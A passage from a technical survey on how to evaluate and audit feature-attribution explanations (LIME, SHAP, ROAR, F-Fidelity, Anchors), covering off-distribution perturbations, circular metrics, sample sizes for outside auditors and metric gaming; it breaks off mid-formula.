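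Averaging several properties into one number hides how explanations differ on each property. Suppose the explanation "high income" scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for catching bad loans, while "postcode" scores the reverse. Both average 0.5, so an auditor who needs the faithful explanation can't identify it from the average.

Schuff and colleagues examined a public leaderboard that combines scores in this way. It ranks systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support each answer. Each system gets a single score for how closely its answers and selected sentences match those chosen by human annotators. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5.

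The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that tend to rise and fall together. People's ratings of whether the answers were correct fell into the same group as the automatic scores for answers, but their ratings of the explanations' usefulness and consistency fell into a different group from the score that determines the leaderboard ranking. A system could therefore rise on the leaderboard without readers finding its explanations more useful. The study did not test whether readers made better decisions.

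## Whether a metric may use inputs unlike the real data

Comprehensiveness deletes words from a film review, and the deletion metric blanks out pixels, so both run the model on altered inputs. Consistency, sufficiency and AXE use only real, unaltered inputs. This choice can change which explanation scores better, and supporters of each approach have reasons to think the other does not measure faithfulness.

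### Importance or strangeness

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "a warm, funny and beautifully acted film" is a favourable review. An evaluator deletes "warm", "funny" and "beautifully acted", leaving "a, and film", and the model's confidence falls to 55%. The deleted words may have been the reason for the prediction. But nobody writes reviews like "a, and film", so the model wasn't trained on such text, and its confidence may have fallen because the text is so odd.

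*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested a network that labelled 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90% of each photograph's pixels were replaced with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way labelled 63.53% correctly. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, so most of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on damaged photographs.

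Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the fall. A model that had learned to handle missing features would have reacted differently, but it would not be the model being explained.

Hase and colleagues also object that the scores from such tests are misleading. People expect a feature's importance to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on accidents such as the random values training started from. Hase and colleagues imagine a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the evaluator replaces it with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The model's confidence on that symbol is largely an accident,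 yet it affects every word's importance score. Two copies of the model trained from different random values could agree about every real word and still get different scores.

### How the choice of neighbourhood picks the winner

Rawal and colleagues argue that many perturbation metrics are circular, because they share the assumptions of the explainers they judge. Take a metric that treats an explanation I as a list of slopes and uses it to forecast the output of a model m at artificial inputs n near a case x:

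forecast at n = m(x) + I·(n − x)

loss = average over cases x of Σ F( m(n), forecast at n ), summed over the inputs n near x

Here F measures the mismatch between the model's output and the forecast. Now imagine an explainer that considers every possible I for each case and returns the one with the smallest loss. No explainer can beat it on this metric, because it minimises exactly what the metric measures. If F is the squared error, three familiar explainers work this way and differ only in the artificial inputs they use:

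- **LIME:** the inputs are copies of x with random noise from a bell curve.
- **The gradient:** the inputs are the same, but the noise shrinks towards zero.
- **SHAP:** the inputs are copies of x with some features swapped for their averages, and some copies count more than others.

For example, suppose a model outputs the cube of its only feature, which is 1 in the case being explained and 0 on average. The gradient at 1 is 3. If we add noise with standard deviation 1 to the feature, the best-fitting line has a slope of 6, because the cube gets steeper further from 0. Replacing the feature with its average lowers the output from 1 to 0, which gives a slope of 1. The table shows each slope's average squared error on three sets of artificial inputs.

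| Explanation | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 1 | Swap for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (slope 3) | 0.003 | 42 | 4 |
| LIME (slope 6) | 0.091 | 33 | 25 |
| SHAP (slope 1) | 0.044 | 58 | 0 |

Each explainer scores best on its own inputs, and each slope is correct for the inputs its explainer uses. If LIME gets the best score with noise of 1, we learn only that LIME and the metric use the same neighbourhood.

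The derivation applies directly to infidelity, which compares the change an explanation predicts with the actual change. Rawal and colleagues extend it to PGI, the prediction gap on important features, because PGI also uses random noise around each case. The extension is weaker because PGI uses an explanation only to choose which features to disturb, not to predict a change. Experiments give it some support, since models built to deceive LIME and SHAP often misled PGI and its counterpart PGU as well. But PGI and PGU also gave good scores to randomly generated explanations, which looks more like unreliability than a bias towards LIME.

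Every metric has an explainer that is certain to get the best score, so having one is not a fault in itself. For example, an explainer could search for the features that maximise its AXE score. The stronger objection is that the neighbourhood is artificial and there is often no good reason to prefer one noise width to another.

### When no real applicant can separate two explanations

Tests on real cases can also mislead, by scoring a wrong explanation as highly as a correct one. Suppose all 500 of the lender's high-income applicants live in the north and all 500 low-income applicants live in the south. The model still uses only income. Explanation B, which names postcode, now scores 1.0 on consistency, sufficiency and AXE, the same as explanation A, which names income.

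To tell A from B, an evaluator has to submit a kind of record that the data doesn't contain, such as a high-income applicant from the south. The model approves this applicant, which shows that B is wrong.

Rawal and colleagues' principle of on-manifold evaluation rules out this test. B must therefore get the same score for this lender as for a second lender whose model uses only postcode, even though B is true only of the second. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) goes further, with an axiom that an explainer must not systematically favour one of two features that are perfectly redundant in the data. By that standard, A is defective because it names income but not postcode.

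Income and postcode may not always match, which weakens the argument for B that they are interchangeable as long as they do. If a well-paid family moves south, the first lender will approve them and the second will refuse them. Even today, while income and postcode match, a regulator who wants to know whether a lender uses postcodes needs a different answer for each lender.

Inputs unlike the real data are a serious concern when they are mutilated texts, such as the review "a, and film", or impossible records, such as a patient whose lowest blood pressure is above their highest. They are much less of a concern when they are plausible, as with a high-income southerner, an ordinary person who happens not to have applied.

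Hase and colleagues' worry about accidents of training still applies. If the lender had trained its model on these 1,000 applicants, any reliance on income over postcode would come from the model's design or random starting point, not from the data. But the regulator would still want to know which feature the model uses.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same conflict between the two versions of SHAP that divided the credit for an approved northerner differently. They differ in how they calculate the expected output when only some features are revealed. If S is the set of revealed features and x_S their values for this applicant:

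observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The observational version averages the model's output over cases that share the revealed values. In the interventional version, "do" means that SHAP sets those values and fills in the other features independently of them, which can produce combinations that never occur. If income and postcode always match, observational SHAP gives each feature 0.25 for an approved applicant, while interventional SHAP still gives income the full 0.5. The two versions give the same values when the features are independent.

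*Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes the two versions by what they measure. The interventional version measures how the prediction would change if a feature were forced to its baseline value, while the observational version measures how the expected prediction changes once the feature's value is known. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, because the observational version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for managing risk, because running a model on unrealistic combinations of feature values can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

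Chen and colleagues think the right version of SHAP depends on the use. They trained a linear model on health-survey records from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. The model did not use BMI, and interventional SHAP gave it no credit. Observational SHAP gave BMI some credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. Crediting BMI is wrong as an account of the model's calculation, but this kind of credit could alert an auditor to a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers had removed.

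They then trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is exactly the change in the prediction from setting that feature to its average. The test is as circular as those Rawal and colleagues criticise, but this does little harm here, because a refused applicant wants to know how changing their record would affect the prediction.

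Observational SHAP worked better than interventional SHAP when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model designed to rely on few genes, which tends to pick one from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Observational SHAP spread credit across the group and so found more of the 40 genes. Interventional SHAP did about as well when applied to a model that spread its weights across correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours. A biologist can switch models because the particular model does not matter, but a regulator has to explain the one the lender actually uses.

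### Retraining after removal

When a metric alters inputs so that they no longer resemble the real data, most remedies try to make the altered inputs familiar to the model. Hooker and colleagues' method, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), takes every image in the training and test sets, removes the pixels that an explainer ranks highest, and trains new networks on the altered images. If the explainer found the important pixels, the new networks should perform badly. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, clearly did better than random choice.

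ROAR's drawback, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different model. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one anyone wanted to explain, and *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. The loan example supports these objections. If an evaluator removes income and retrains, the new model can use postcode and still make every decision correctly. Income would then appear not to matter, although the original model used no other feature. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is gone.

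Their own demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. Only four of its 16 features contained information about the label, and they removed the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began to remove the informative four, which they count as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features shared a common source of noise, and a model fitted to such data uses the 12 to cancel the noise in the four. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model depended on the 12, while ROAR correctly reflected which features contained information about the label.

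*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves with an example that an explanation can even improve its ROAR score by losing information about the model. Suppose the label always equals the first of two random bits. One explainer names whichever bit the model uses, which is sometimes the second. Another always names the first bit, regardless of the model. This explainer gets the better ROAR score because removing the first bit always removes the information that determines the label.

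Song and colleagues found the same effect in images. Blurring an explanation cannot add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for a variant called ROAD. This is probably because removing pixels according to a blurred explanation takes out solid patches, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels does. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were 71% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate when a random rectangle of the same size was removed.

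### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues instead train the original model on each text plus a copy with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) used a similar method on the language model RoBERTa and found no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets.

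Training models with gaps can also reverse the ranking of explainers. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Anchors had a better ERASER sufficiency score than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better), but LIME did better for models trained with gaps (27.1 against 31.0).

If the developers deploy the model trained this way, the evaluator is at least testing the model that people use. But an outsider cannot apply the method to a model already in service. The training may also change what the model relies on. For example, a lender's model that sometimes has to decide without an applicant's income will learn to use postcode instead. Removing income would then no longer change the decision, and the explanation "income" would get a low comprehensiveness score.

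Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, give the training to a copy of the model. They fine-tune the copy on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share β of the whole. They then remove a random selection of the features an explanation names, and never more than the copy has learned to handle:

number removed = min( α × size of explanation, β × size of input )

Here α is the share of the explanation the evaluator wants to remove. The same copy works for every explainer, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each. The random gaps also avoid a leak in ROAR, where the retrained network can infer the answer from the shape of the removed area.

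Zheng and colleagues tested the metric on image explanations to which they had added increasing amounts of noise, so they knew the correct ranking. The table shows how well each test recovered that ranking for Grad-CAM explanations. A score of −1 is perfect, and 1 means the ranking was exactly backwards. R-Fidelity removes random parts of the explanation but does not fine-tune the model.

| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
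|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best on both datasets, while ROAR almost exactly reversed one ranking. On short film reviews, ordinary removal ranked the explanations correctly, so F-Fidelity could not improve on it. These results are good evidence that F-Fidelity detects random damage, but they do not show that the fine-tuned copy relies on the same features as the original. This limitation matters most when one feature can substitute for another.

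### Realistic replacements and corrected outputs

An evaluator can keep the model unchanged and replace the removed parts of an input with realistic content. Hase and colleagues replaced words with likely alternatives from a language model and averaged the classifiers' predictions. Accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best method, which was either inserting a mask symbol or having the classifier ignore the missing words. They interpret this as a sign that the generated texts were less like the classifiers' training data. Accuracy may also have fallen because the new words changed the meaning. If a generator turns "a funny film" into "a dull film", a good sentiment classifier should change its prediction.

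Realistic replacements also let a generator infer a removed feature from related ones, as when an image generator fills a deleted patch of snow with more snow. A generator trained on the lender's fully matched data will give every northerner a high income, so removing a northerner's income changes nothing because the generator restores it.

Recent work casts doubt on whether image generators are worth using in explainers. Integrated Gradients moves from a black image to the real one through unnaturally dark pictures, and several newer methods use generators to supply more natural steps. In November 2026, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* tested this idea on three datasets and two classifiers. Straight paths from random noise, with no generator, matched or beat the generated paths in all six combinations. Averaging over several noise images gave the best result of 15 methods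 on seven of nine measures. These results show that a more realistic path does not guarantee a better score, but they cannot show that realism is unimportant, because the measures included deletion and insertion, which themselves use unnatural images.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) treats the problem as a bias in the model's outputs, such as inflated confidence, when parts of the input are missing. Calibration rescales those outputs without changing the model's weights. This is less intrusive than retraining, but the metric's score then depends on the calibration as well as the model.

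### Evidence for a particular use

A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcode has to change postcodes and see whether the decisions change. It helps to check whether the altered records describe people who could exist, which someone who knows the area can judge even if no such person has applied. Realistic edits are often possible in text too. The CHIVE system renamed a function's parameters to find out why a language model had misread some code, and the result was still code that a programmer might have written.

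Where realistic edits are impossible, as with most deleted pixels, an evaluator can check how much the scores depend on arbitrary factors. Developers can train several copies of the model from different random starting points and rank the explainers on each copy. If the copies behave alike on real inputs but the rankings differ, the rankings reflect randomness in training more than anything the models learned. An outsider who cannot retrain the model can try several replacements for the deleted inputs and see whether the ranking changes.

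It also helps to know whether the features are related, because the two versions of SHAP agree when the features are independent. Selbæk and Hammer suggest using their rescaling of partial dependence curves as a quick test. If rescaling makes the curves better at predicting the model's output on new cases, the features are probably related. Noisy curves can also produce an improvement, so the evaluator has to compare it with the improvement for the same type of model on independent features.

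Someone who only wants to predict a lender's decisions can use real cases, provided they come from the population the lender will serve. The best check is a later batch of applicants. If well-paid people have started moving south, predictions based on the explanation "postcode" will begin to fail. A biologist can instead test the highest-ranked genes in the laboratory and see how many affect the response to the drug.

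## How many cases an outsider needs to check explanations

A later batch of applicants can show that an explanation has stopped working only if enough of them receive that explanation. If a lender's file contains a single refusal explained by "three credit cards opened since March", nobody can tell from it whether that explanation reliably goes with a refusal. An outsider who has only records needs to know how many cases with the same explanation are enough.

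### Estimating a score from a file

Dasgupta and colleagues estimate consistency and sufficiency by comparing each case in a file with the others. For case i, let Nᵢ be the number of cases that match its explanation, including case i itself, and let Mᵢ be the number of those with the same prediction as case i. For consistency, a match is a case with the same explanation. For sufficiency, it is a case to which the explanation applies. With n cases in the file:

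estimate = (1/n) Σ (Mᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1), counting a case as 0 if Nᵢ = 1

Subtracting 1 removes the case itself, which would always agree. Suppose a file contains two approved northerners, one refused northerner and one refused southerner, and each applicant's explanation is their postcode. Each approved northerner agrees with one of the two other northerners and scores 0.5. The refused northerner agrees with neither and scores 0. The southerner has no other southerner to be compared with and also scores 0, so the estimate is 0.25.

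Counting unmatched cases as 0 makes the estimate too low on average. Leaving the southerner out would raise it to 0.33, but the score would then exclude rare explanations, which could all be wrong. A compromise is to keep counting unmatched cases as 0 and also report their share of all cases. On average, the true score lies between the estimate and the estimate plus that share.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

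mean squared error ≤ 4/n + ( Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1) q(π)) )²

The sum runs over every possible explanation π, where p(π) is the share of the population that receives π and q(π) is the share that matches it. The first term covers random variation between samples. The second is the bias, which comes from explanations that appear once or never. For example, an explanation that one applicant in 10,000 receives or matches will usually be missing from a file of 1,000. If it does appear, it will probably appear once and count as 0. The exponential for this explanation is about 0.90, so the estimate misses about 90% of what it should contribute.

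They also derive a sample size that is always sufficient. If there are K possible explanations, the mean squared error is at most ε when

n ≥ K × (12/ε) × ln(3/ε)

For ε = 0.1, this is about 26,000 cases for 64 possible explanations and about 836,000 for 2,048. The guarantee is still weak, because a mean squared error of 0.1 allows a typical error of about 0.3. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 requires ε = 0.01, or about 14 million cases for 2,048 explanations.

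In practice, far fewer cases were enough. Dasgupta and colleagues trained decision trees on census records and used each tree as its own explainer, so the true consistency and sufficiency were 1.0. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, and so 2,048 possible explanations, the estimate reached 0.9 with 4,300 cases.

Most of the gap arises because the sample-size formula is much looser than the error limit behind it. With n cases, each explanation adds at most about 0.37/(n − 1) to the bias, whatever its share of the population. With 2,048 possible explanations and 4,300 cases, the bias is therefore at most 0.18, not far above the 0.10 in the experiment. By the same calculation, about 2,400 cases are enough for ε = 0.1 and 7,700 for ε = 0.01, or roughly one to four cases per possible explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found a similar gap when computing explanations instead of checking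 them. On the census data, its guarantee required about 10¹¹ samples, but about 1,000 were enough. An impossibly large number from such a formula is therefore not a good reason to abandon an audit.

Checking one explanation can take more cases than scoring the explainer as a whole. To estimate an explanation's consistency to within ε, an outsider needs on the order of 1/ε² cases that received the same explanation, and these may be hard to find. The broad census rule that Anchors gave to 2,364 records is easy to check. When Dasgupta and colleagues raised Anchors' precision target, one of those records got a narrower rule, shared by only 53 records. The narrower rule's sufficiency was 0.98 instead of 0.95, but an outsider would need about 45 times as many records to check its consistency equally well.

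### Explanations that never repeat

If every explanation is different, no number of cases is enough to check them. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this with two explainers for a model that puts half of an infinite population in each class. The first gives every case its own explanation, such as a serial number. Each explanation goes with only one prediction, so consistency is 1. The second pairs each case in one class with a case in the other and gives both the same explanation. Each explanation then goes with both predictions equally often, so consistency is 0.5.

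In any finite sample from an infinite population, the chance of drawing both members of a pair is zero. The outsider therefore sees a list of different serial numbers from either explainer, so they cannot tell which explainer produced it. Sufficiency is also impossible to estimate if each number applies only to the cases that receive it.

Real populations are finite, which makes checking slightly easier. Among a million applicants, a random file of 3,000 would contain at least one such pair about 99% of the time. One pair with the same explanation but different decisions proves that consistency is below 1. Knowing how an explainer works can also show, without any data, whether it is consistent. This is how we know that SHAP is perfectly consistent, even though its explanations almost never repeat.

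An outsider who doesn't know this can round the numbers until explanations start to repeat. The table shows the estimated consistency of SHAP on four datasets.

| Dataset | Exact values | Two decimals | One decimal | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Heart | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Chess | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.33 |

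On Adult, rounding to one decimal reduced the share of unique explanations from 98% to 8% and raised the estimate from 0.02 to 0.95. On Chess, every explanation was still unique at one decimal, so the estimate stayed at 0.0. Keeping only the signs reduced the share of unique explanations on Chess to 2%, but the estimate rose only to 0.33. The 0.0 reflects a lack of matching cases, while the 0.33 is probably accurate, because the signs of six numbers are a poor guide to which of 17 classes the model chose.

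Rounding therefore changes the explanation as well as making it easier to check. If the lender's explanations were all rounded to the same value, the outsider could estimate their consistency very accurately, but it would be 0.5, the chance that two random applicants get the same decision. The choice of rounding can also determine which explainer scores higher. On Adult, SHAP scored 0.95 and LIME 0.77 when values were rounded to one decimal. When only the signs were kept, LIME still scored 0.77 but SHAP fell to 0.68, partly because its patterns of signs repeated less often. Dasgupta and colleagues recommend trying several methods of rounding. That is sensible when designing explanations that others can check, but an auditor comparing explainers should choose the rounding before seeing the scores.

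Scores depend on the population, so a file can also go out of date. If people move house until postcode matches income for only 70% of the lender's applicants, the consistency of the explanation "postcode" falls from 0.82 to 0.58. An explanation that was common in the old population may be rare in the new one, so the outsider may need a newer, larger file.

### Explanations that cover a region

Even when no two explanations are the same, the cases they cover may overlap. An Anchors rule for one applicant can cover thousands of others, and an outsider can check whether the model's predictions for them agree with the rule. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases such a check needs when the outsider does not trust whoever provides the explanations, such as a company that screens job applications and wants to look fair.

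Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the model's prediction and an explanation for each, and nothing else. Each explanation consists of a region R around the case x and a simple rule g for predicting the model's output there. For Anchors, R is a box and g gives the same prediction throughout. Gradient methods do not specify a region, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg interpret them as describing a ball around the case, divided by a flat boundary. They treat LIME similarly. The local loss is the share of the region where the rule is wrong:

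local loss at x = Pr( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R )

The auditor picks a threshold γ, such as 10%, and estimates the share of cases whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. Averaging the losses would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. Passing this audit is only a minimum requirement, since a provider could give accurate local rules that mislead people in other ways.

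Locality is the smallest share of the data in any one explanation's region. If locality is one in a million, at least one explanation applies to only a millionth of the population, and an auditor with 10,000 cases will probably see nobody else it applies to.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that locality largely determines how many cases an audit needs. Write λ for locality, ε₁ for the relative margin the auditor allows around the threshold γ, and ε₂ for the permitted error in the final share. Ignoring logarithms, it is enough to have on the order of

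1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases. The auditor divides the file into two parts and uses the second to check the explanations in the first. They skip any explanation with too few cases in its region, calculate the error rate of each of the others, and report the share above γ.

The lower bound shows that no cleverer method can escape the dependence on locality. With t as the larger of the two margins and c and c′ as constants, any auditor with fewer than about

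c / ( t × λ^(1 − c′t) )

cases will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and explainer. When the margins are small, this number is nearly proportional to 1/λ, as the sufficient number is. Halving the smallest region therefore roughly doubles the number of cases required in the hardest situations.

The bounds are much less informative about the actual number of cases needed. With margins of 0.01, a threshold of 10% and a locality of one in a million, the constants in the proofs imply that about 13,000 cases are too few and that more than 100 trillion are enough.

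### Why the auditor cannot pool weak evidence

An auditor with only one case per region might hope to combine thousands of regions into a reliable estimate. Suppose they want to know how many explanations are wrong for more than 15% of their region, and consider two possibilities:

- Half of the explanations are never wrong, and the other half are wrong for 20% of their region.
- Every explanation is wrong for 10% of its region.

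Half of the explanations fail under the first possibility and none under the second. But if the auditor sees only one case per region, 10% of the cases contradict the explanation for their region under both possibilities, so checking more regions would not help. With two cases per region, the auditor could begin to tell the possibilities apart, because both cases would contradict the explanation in 2% of regions under the first and 1% under the second.

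Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof uses a more elaborate version of this. They divide the data into small boxes and give every case in a box the same explanation, that the model always outputs +1 there. They choose the boxes' error rates from one of two lists. The lists produce different shares of failed explanations, but their averages match, as do the averages of their squares, cubes and so on up to a high power. As a result, any set of outputs from a few cases in one box is equally likely under both lists. With margins of 0.01, even 23 cases from the same box give no information about which list was used. If a box holds a millionth of the data, it takes 24 million cases on average to get 24 from that box.

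### Three thin shells

How small the regions are in practice is a separate question. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg answer it for one artificial dataset with d features, where d is at least 5. The cases are spread evenly over three spheres with the same centre and slightly different radii. The model outputs +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. They consider explanations that draw a ball around a case and divide it with a flat boundary. For any case on the outer sphere, such an explanation either

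- is wrong for at least 1/6 of its region, or
- covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data.

The second limit is 1 in 81 with 5 features, about 1 in 20,000 with 10, and less than 1 in a billion with 20.

The theorem relies on two facts about spheres. A flat boundary can separate two neighbouring spheres only within a small patch, because their surfaces are curved. In high dimensions, even a patch that looks fairly wide contains a tiny fraction of a sphere's surface. The proof shows that any ball holding more than 3^(1−d) of the data must include a cap on one of the spheres that extends at least 60 degrees from the cap's centre. Two matching caps on neighbouring spheres then contain at least half of the ball's data between them. Any flat boundary is wrong for at least a third of the cases in these caps, and therefore for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball.

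This is a valid warning about high dimensions, but the example is extreme. With 20 features, the radii of the outer and middle spheres differ by less than a millionth, and the middle and inner spheres are much closer still. Few real models are likely to change their answer twice over such a short distance. The result is also specific to flat boundaries inside balls, since a rule based on distance from the centre would explain every case correctly.

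Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that locality must be tiny for images, because a map of the important pixels in one photograph would rarely be useful for understanding another. This is plausible, but they do not measure locality on real data. They accept that auditors may be able to check Anchors on tables with few columns. The census rules support this, since the broad one applied to nearly half of the test records and the narrower one to about a tenth.

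### When one tiny region does not matter

Locality depends on the smallest region, so a single unusual explanation can make it very small. An audit can still work in this case, because errors about a few unusual cases hardly affect the overall result.

Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, give a more exact condition for explanations that, like Anchors, predict the same output throughout a region. They study how many cases are needed to estimate the average prediction in every region with an average squared error of at most ε. Let α be the size of the largest group of cases in which no case falls inside another's region. If α is finite, the number of cases needed is at most proportional to α/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their full result replaces α with two more precise counts that also depend on the model's possible predictions, and they prove a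 nearly matching lower bound.

Suppose a lender gives each approved applicant the explanation "your income is at least £X", where X is the applicant's own income. Almost every explanation is different, so the outsider cannot estimate consistency. The highest earner's region contains almost nobody, so locality is close to zero. But for any two applicants, the one with the higher income falls inside the other's region, so α is 1. A modest file is enough to estimate how often these explanations hold. If every applicant received one, the bias in Dasgupta and colleagues' estimate of sufficiency would be at most 1/n, or 0.001 for a file of 1,000.

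Bressan and colleagues also prove that cases whose regions each contain at most a share s of the data make up at most 2αs of the population. If α is 10, at most 2% of cases have regions that contain a thousandth of the data or less. An auditor who ignored those cases would be wrong about the overall share of failed explanations by at most two percentage points.

Their result also supports the pessimistic conclusion for high-dimensional data. If explanations describe many small, separate regions, α and the number of cases required are both very large. They leave open how to extend the analysis to explanations with a boundary inside the region, such as LIME's.

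### Auditors who can choose their questions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's bounds apply to auditors who cannot choose their cases. An auditor who can query the model can generate cases inside a small region instead of waiting for them, but those cases may be unlike any the model receives in use. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think auditing high-dimensional explanations will require a third party with more access, possibly including the model's parameters or training data.

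*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how an auditor can test whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as postcode. The auditor chooses each query and receives a prediction and an explanation. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of records that differ only in postcode. If postcode changes the decision in at least 1% of such pairs, about 300 pairs are enough for a 95% chance of finding one where it does.

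Explanations can shorten this search. If the model is linear, one counterfactual explanation is enough to check whether it uses the postcode. The smallest change to a record that reverses the decision is in the direction of the model's weights, so if that change leaves the postcode the same, the postcode's weight is zero. For decision trees, the auditor can ask for the path behind each decision and check whether the feature is on it. For a census-data tree with 1,158 nodes, this took about 10 queries on average, compared with 160 random tests.

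These savings depend on truthful explanations, and checking whether they are truthful can cancel the savings. Suppose a provider claims that an Anchors rule is right for 95% of the cases it covers. Verifying this to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 of those cases. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing the feature directly, without explanations, if the provider is likely to lie. If the provider answers every query using a different model from the one it deploys, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider give the model to a trusted third party, who would then answer the queries.

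### Why records cannot expose false SHAP values

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude SHAP because its values do not come with a region or a local rule. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) instead ask whether an explanation rules out any predictions the model might make for other cases, beyond those already ruled out by the model's prediction for the explained case.

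If a model can be a decision tree of any depth, an outsider cannot check one applicant's SHAP values against the model's predictions for other people, even a thousand of them. Whatever those predictions are, some tree makes all of them and also gives the applicant those SHAP values. This is because the values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for records that share at least one feature value with the applicant. When features are continuous measurements, two real people almost never share an exact value. A deep enough tree can therefore produce the required outputs for the artificial records SHAP uses and still make any predictions for the real people in the file.

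Günther and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of explained cases. An outsider could still catch a provider whose SHAP values do not add up to the right total. But if the totals are right and some tree could have produced the values, the outsider cannot prove them false from any file of records.

By this strict standard, an Anchors rule with 95% precision is also uninformative, because every other case in a file might be among the 5% of exceptions. That would be extremely unlikely in a large random sample, so the auditor in Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework can still estimate the rule's error rate. SHAP values come with no comparable claim about how often something should happen among other applicants, so they give the auditor no error rate to estimate.

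If an outsider knows that the model is a tree that applies at most K tests to each case, SHAP values do rule out some predictions. Such a tree has at most 2^K leaves (2,048 for K = 11), so once the file contains more than 2^K cases, fitting them can use up every leaf and leave none for adjusting the SHAP values separately. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers include information of this kind with their explanations, such as how stable or simple the model is, but the outsider would then need a way to verify that information too.

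## Whether the scores hold when someone optimises for them

An outsider checking a provider's explanations also has to consider that the provider may have chosen them for their scores. A metric can be a good guide to faithfulness among explainers whose designers never looked at it, but once people select explainers by that metric, they also find ones that score well for reasons other than faithfulness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

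This can happen with the lender's file. AXE predicts each decision from the decisions on similar applicants, comparing them only on the feature the explanation names. Suppose explainer D names postcode for the 900 applicants whose postcode matches their income, and income for the other 100. AXE then predicts all 1,000 decisions correctly, so D scores 1.0, the same as explanation A. D's consistency is also 1.0, because only approved applicants get "lives in the north" and only refused ones get "lives in the south". But D gives 900 people a reason the model never used. Few honest designers would build D, but a program that searched for the highest AXE score could produce it, because the score doesn't penalise those false reasons.

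Researchers may optimise for a score by reporting the settings that favour their method, and developers may do so by training an explainer or a model to raise its score. A provider may also do so to hide something.

### Researchers who choose the settings

To run a metric that removes pixels in order of importance, a researcher has to choose how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with, how to turn the resulting curve into one number, and whether to rescale the attributions. Published papers make these choices differently, so a researcher can defend many combinations. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared three explainers on images of handwritten digits. When they replaced pixels with random noise, gradients had the best score (20.2, where lower is better) and layer-wise relevance propagation had the worst (25.2). When they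 blurred the pixels instead, layer-wise relevance propagation had the best score (19.3) and gradients came second (23.0).

They describe the manipulation as an optimisation problem. With scores arranged so that higher is better, the researcher looks for the accepted setting a that maximises

score(favourite, a) − Σ score(rival, a)

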